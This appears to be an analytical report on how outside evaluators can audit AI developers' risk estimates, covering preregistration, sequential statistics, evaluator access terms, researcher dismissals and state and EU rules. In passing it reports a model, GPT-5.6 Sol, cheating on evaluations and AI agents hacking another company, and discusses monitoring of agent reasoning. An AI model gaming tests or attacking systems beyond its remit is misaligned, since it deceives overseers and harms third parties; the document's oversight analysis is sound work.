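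Researchers can secretly look at the results before they preregister a plan. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) prevents this by committing to test models that do not exist yet. ("P-hacking" means trying different analyses until one gives the desired result.) The researchers first tried 11 configurations on 14 existing models. They then fixed their data, settings, exclusion rules and criteria for which future models would qualify. Six qualifying models later came out, starting with Grok 4.20. An outside evaluator could do the same with a developer's next release. A developer would have to commit before training produced the first snapshots, because it can test its own models long before the public can.

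The main objection is that a rigid plan prevents real corrections. METR could hardly have been expected to keep a known error in its time horizons just because the error had been there from the start, and few people writing a plan would have foreseen all the ways GPT-5.6 Sol cheated. Developers who had to follow their first plan whatever happened would sometimes publish estimates they knew to be wrong.

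But a plan can allow revisions if the developer keeps and publishes both versions. In the physics study, researchers who find a flaw leave the original file in place for the experiments they ran under it. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a preregistered audit of academic AI evaluations, lists where it departed from its plan. METR kept both versions of two reviews, one of Anthropic's section on automated research and one of the sabotage report.

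When both versions of an estimate are kept, someone still has to decide which one a release should depend on. If a developer can always act on the revised estimate, the original is only useful to people who read it afterwards. A cautious rule would require the stricter version's safeguards until an outsider has checked the correction, though this would sometimes delay a harmless model because of a bug. Developers could also write lenient plans from the start, so somebody needs to review the pass marks and check that the developer kept to them.

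### Statistics that allow repeated looks

Ordinary statistical tests assume that the tester chose the number of attempts in advance. *CELEUS* (2026) notes that many efficient methods for evaluating language models make the same assumption, so their confidence intervals may fail if evaluators keep checking the results and stop when they like. A developer can either fix the number of attempts in its plan or use statistics that remain valid however often it checks the results.

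*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of recent statistical methods, explains one such approach as a bet. Suppose a developer wants to show that its model's success rate on a dangerous task is below a threshold of 20%. The developer starts with an imaginary $1, which grows by 12.5% each time the model fails and halves each time it succeeds. If the true success rate is exactly 20%, the bet is fair, because 0.8 × 1.125 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1. If the rate is higher, the developer loses money on average. So if the model has reached the threshold, the chance that the money ever grows to $20 is at most one in 20. The developer can check the total after every attempt and stop as soon as it reaches $20.

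This freedom requires extra attempts. With the bet, the developer needs 26 failures in a row to reach $20, whereas 14 would be enough in an ordinary test fixed at 14 attempts. If the model's true success rate is 10%, the bet takes a little over 80 attempts on average. That is practical for short automated tests, but would usually be impractical for trials in which biologists spend 16 hours with a model.

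Researchers are now applying these methods to language models. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares how quickly different betting methods let an evaluator stop. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) uses related methods to rank models.

*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) takes a Bayesian approach, in which the evaluator starts with a prior belief about the model's ability, updates it with each result, and stops testing once the estimate is precise enough. This suits a capability test because a favourable result does not end the test any sooner than an equally precise adverse one. The paper argues that Bayesian conclusions are valid whatever rule the evaluator used to stop, but *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* reports that Bayes factors, a common Bayesian measure of evidence, are unaffected by the stopping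 rule only under specific conditions on the prior and the hypotheses. *Knowing When to Stop* also warns that its method can fail if the model changes during testing or if earlier results influence which questions the evaluator asks next.

These guarantees allow for repeated looks at the results, but only within one complete series of attempts. They do not hold if the developer excludes some successes by calling them "crashes", or abandons a losing bet and starts again with a new dollar. With five separate bets on a model exactly at the threshold, the chance that at least one reaches $20 could be as high as 23%, so an auditor needs to know how many bets the developer started.

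## Access, independence and legal duties

These methods work only if an auditor can obtain the developer's records and report what they show. The auditor needs to see the first versions of estimates and interview the staff involved. They also need to be free to publish their findings, including what they requested and did not get, because otherwise even an audit with full access is useful mainly to the company.

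Developers restrict access and publication mainly to protect trade secrets. This is a serious concern when an auditor studies how fast a company's models are improving, because the evidence may reveal how the company improves them. It is a weaker reason to withhold a record of revisions. When Anthropic disclosed how sixteen of its staff first answered the Claude Opus 4.6 survey, competitors learned nothing about how to train a model. An auditor could usually report how many results a developer rechecked, when, and which way they changed, while revealing hardly any technical detail.

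### From a veto to employee-like access

METR carried out its May 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report under a mutual non-disclosure agreement. Only a small team at METR could see the private material, and the team discussed it with Anthropic staff in a shared Slack channel. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and both versions of the review on 27 April. Anthropic had control over the text, meant mainly for redacting sensitive information, and could also veto the whole review. But it let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if none appeared.

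Sending drafts to the developer can bias an audit, even if the developer has no veto and all its corrections are right. The developer will point out mistakes that make it look worse than it is, but has little reason to mention mistakes in its favour. An auditor can offset this by asking someone outside the company to look for mistakes that make the developer look better than it is.

The terms Anthropic announced on 15 October are much better for tracing revisions. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing the withheld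 information. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch.

With access like this in February, METR could probably have read the follow-up messages instead of summaries. It could also have asked the eleven staff who gave favourable answers whether anyone had checked those answers.

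Reuters writes that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits to METR, whereas UA.News writes that Anthropic may remove these three categories from METR's publications. This difference matters because an auditor who has read a document can judge whether removing it changes the conclusion, but one who never sees it may not know it exists. Legal privilege is the category most likely to matter for selective revision, because if a company's lawyers supervised the recheck of an alarming result, some of the messages about it might be privileged.

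### Anthropic's three tiers of evaluators

Anthropic is developing three levels of access for outside evaluators.

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrowly scoped investigations | Anthropic must approve | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can publicly challenge redactions | None named |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

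SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic had changed its novel-weapons threshold in May and then found it unusually hard to decide whether Claude Mythos 5 had crossed it. So the reviewer of one of the company's least certain estimates has the weakest right to publish. Details about biological weapons can be dangerous to publish, so there is good reason to let Anthropic redact them, but that does not require control over the whole text. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after this review.

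Anthropic told Reuters, in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, that it reserves the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports while they learn how its models operate and establish a working relationship. It said that evaluators it has worked with before control their methods, conclusions and what they publish. The risk is that a new evaluator will write its first reports knowing that Anthropic will later decide whether to give it the same control.

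These terms were still in dispute shortly before the announcement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

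### Objections to embedded evaluators

Anthropic has given independent researchers employee-level access, an arrangement it compared to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He said banks get whole teams of examiners, who rotate and follow methods developed over decades. He expected six people with an employee's access to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomed the arrangement as the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

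The assessment of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked another AI company in July, supports Krell's point. Researchers from the AI safety non-profits METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received fuller transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

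The objection is weaker for an audit of one estimate. Two people could read sixteen survey forms and interview every respondent within a week. Six people cannot check every estimate in a large company, but they can choose which ones to trace. Staff who don't know the choice in advance have a reason to keep good records of every estimate.

Critics also worry about Anthropic and OpenAI choosing their own evaluators. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up for privileged access, whether or not anyone says so. METR and Redwood said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report on the Hugging Face incident. They also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI. They stood by their findings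 and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions of non-public information, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. Their openness helps readers, but it also shows that an evaluator can hold back even when the developer has no veto over the report.

METR depends less on developers' money than some other evaluators do. METR's *Featured Research* states that it does not accept payment for its evaluations and risk reviews, though companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. METR therefore has no fee to lose if it publishes an adverse finding, but it could still lose the access its work depends on.

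Faculty has a more conventional conflict of interest. Anthropic named Faculty, which belongs to the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator in September. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic had announced a multi-year partnership to sell Claude-based services to businesses and train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. An adverse finding by Faculty could therefore hurt its parent company's sales. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that independence and transparency are critical because evaluators are useful only if people trust them. That is true, but it does not remove the conflict. Accenture could help by disclosing how much it earns from Claude-related work and keeping the staff who sell those services out of the evaluation.

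In September, evaluators published an open letter setting out minimum conditions for their work. They asked for independent control of their findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, have signed the letter. METR's proposal, published the day before Anthropic's announcement, would also have developers allow private interviews with staff and prompt publication, and disclose limits on access.

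### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. He wrote that OpenAI said it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said he believed the real reason was that he had spent months warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He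 understood this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied.

OpenAI said the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told reporters that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. It has not said publicly what else they did.

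From both sides' accounts, contact with outside evaluators seems to have been at least part of the dispute, but the two sides disagree about whether the researchers broke a rule. An outsider cannot settle that without seeing the rule and the messages. Even if OpenAI is right, the dismissals may discourage other staff from talking to auditors, because colleagues who don't know what the three researchers did wrong can't tell which conversations are safe. An employee who changed a survey answer after a manager contacted them might well decide not to tell an auditor. OpenAI could reduce this effect by telling staff in writing what they may discuss with an evaluator.

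The three wrote to OpenAI's safety leadership asking the company to keep working with outside researchers, and OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations. Korbak and Balesni feared that the company would use the dismissals as a reason to pull back from METR. OpenAI has not ended the relationship so far.

### OpenAI's embedded assessments

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September to match Anthropic's commitment to employee-level access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot programme as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the terms fell short of the pledge.

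Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, has the longest pilot among those whose length is public. A team of six will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI has agreed that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

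Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it in interviews unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, which is a serious obstacle to tracing revisions. Suppose an engineer says that a manager asked her three times to reconsider an alarming estimate, always in conversation. Apollo might have no other evidence, so it would need OpenAI to confirm her account. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how that limited its conclusions, but readers would not learn what the engineer had said.

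OpenAI also decides in advance which employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none has access to OpenAI's internal Slack. Slack may be the best place to find out who asked for a revision and why. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

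Transluce's pilot is closer to an audit of OpenAI's estimates, because it will examine how well the company's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff will be able to study selected tests, a large number of past transcripts and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that this access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the team members and any request for more material, but Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs. Transluce can publish results only for released models, but an unredacted version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could therefore find out if OpenAI selectively revised an estimate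 for an internal model, although the public could not.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and will set its own priorities there. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, reports that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is narrower than METR's own proposal for such assessments. Goodfire, which analyses how models work internally, will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thought this looked more like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

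### What state laws require

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. If they make a material change to it, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This requirement covers changes to capability thresholds, but some proposals go further and would have developers list every change.

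The law requires less disclosure of changes to estimates. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. It does not have to publish earlier results or disclose that it revised them. It must also send a state office summaries of its assessments of the risks from using models internally, normally every three months. The state can compare these summaries over time, but they don't show earlier estimates that the developer revised before sending them.

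SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. This could cover a developer that revised an estimate and then misrepresented the evidence. But the law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. That exemption would probably protect an engineer who sincerely believes that every alarming result contained a bug, even if nobody looked for bugs in the reassuring results. So the prohibition applies more easily to deception about an estimate than to honest selective revision.

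The law's whistleblower protections have similar gaps. They cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which may exclude an infrastructure engineer who only filled in a survey. The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A polite request to reconsider a survey answer may not meet either condition. SB 53 protects disclosures to the state attorney general, federal authorities, managers and colleagues with authority to investigate, but not to private evaluators such as METR. The concerns Korbak raised inside OpenAI might therefore have had more protection under this law than anything he told METR.

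Older laws may matter too. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, alleging that the company created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading the public as well as endangering it. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations, according to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI company has identified, and that it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The case concerns how OpenAI secured and monitored its tests, but if a court accepts that assurances about testing can mislead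 the public, someone could make a similar argument about a risk estimate that a company knew to be wrong.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's approach, requiring developers to publish frameworks and report safety incidents, with penalties for false statements. It covers changes to a framework directly, but changes to an estimate mainly if the developer misrepresents them.

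Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. How closely these audits examine revised estimates will depend on what the auditors test. If auditors check only whether a developer followed its framework, Anthropic's handling of the Claude Opus 4.6 survey might pass, since Anthropic had set no pass mark for the survey in advance. If they must also check whether the developer's evidence supports its conclusions, they will have reason to ask for the first survey answers. An annual audit could still come months after the release that depended on the estimate.

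### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union comes closest to regulating revisions to estimates. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter must keep a safety framework and record how and why they change it. They must also send the AI Office a report on each model the chapter covers, explaining why they consider its risks acceptable.

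If something materially undermines that explanation, the developer must update the report and include a changelog that gives the reasons. The duty therefore applies to estimates as well as frameworks. But it starts with the first report the developer submits, so the changelog would not show that a survey had gone from five adverse answers to none before then. The public may also see only a summary.

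Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can request any information it needs to assess compliance, which could include drafts, original survey answers and discarded test runs. It can obtain these records only if it asks for them and the developer has kept them. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent violations, including misleading answers to its requests. A developer with a turnover of €50 billion could face a fine of €1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

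### The Long-Term Benefit Trust's power to require a review

Under Anthropic's policy, its Long-Term Benefit Trust can require an external review of a risk report even when the policy does not automatically require one. If Anthropic revised its estimate to just below the threshold for automated research, it would avoid the automatic review, but the Trust could still demand one.

It is unclear whether the Trust has ever used this power. Reuters describes the work of METR and SecureBio as arrangements with the company. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic, so they should find it easier than the company's managers to ask for a review that might delay a release. But they depend on the company for information, and are more likely to see a reason to ask for a review if they receive the first estimates and internal criticism along with the finished report.
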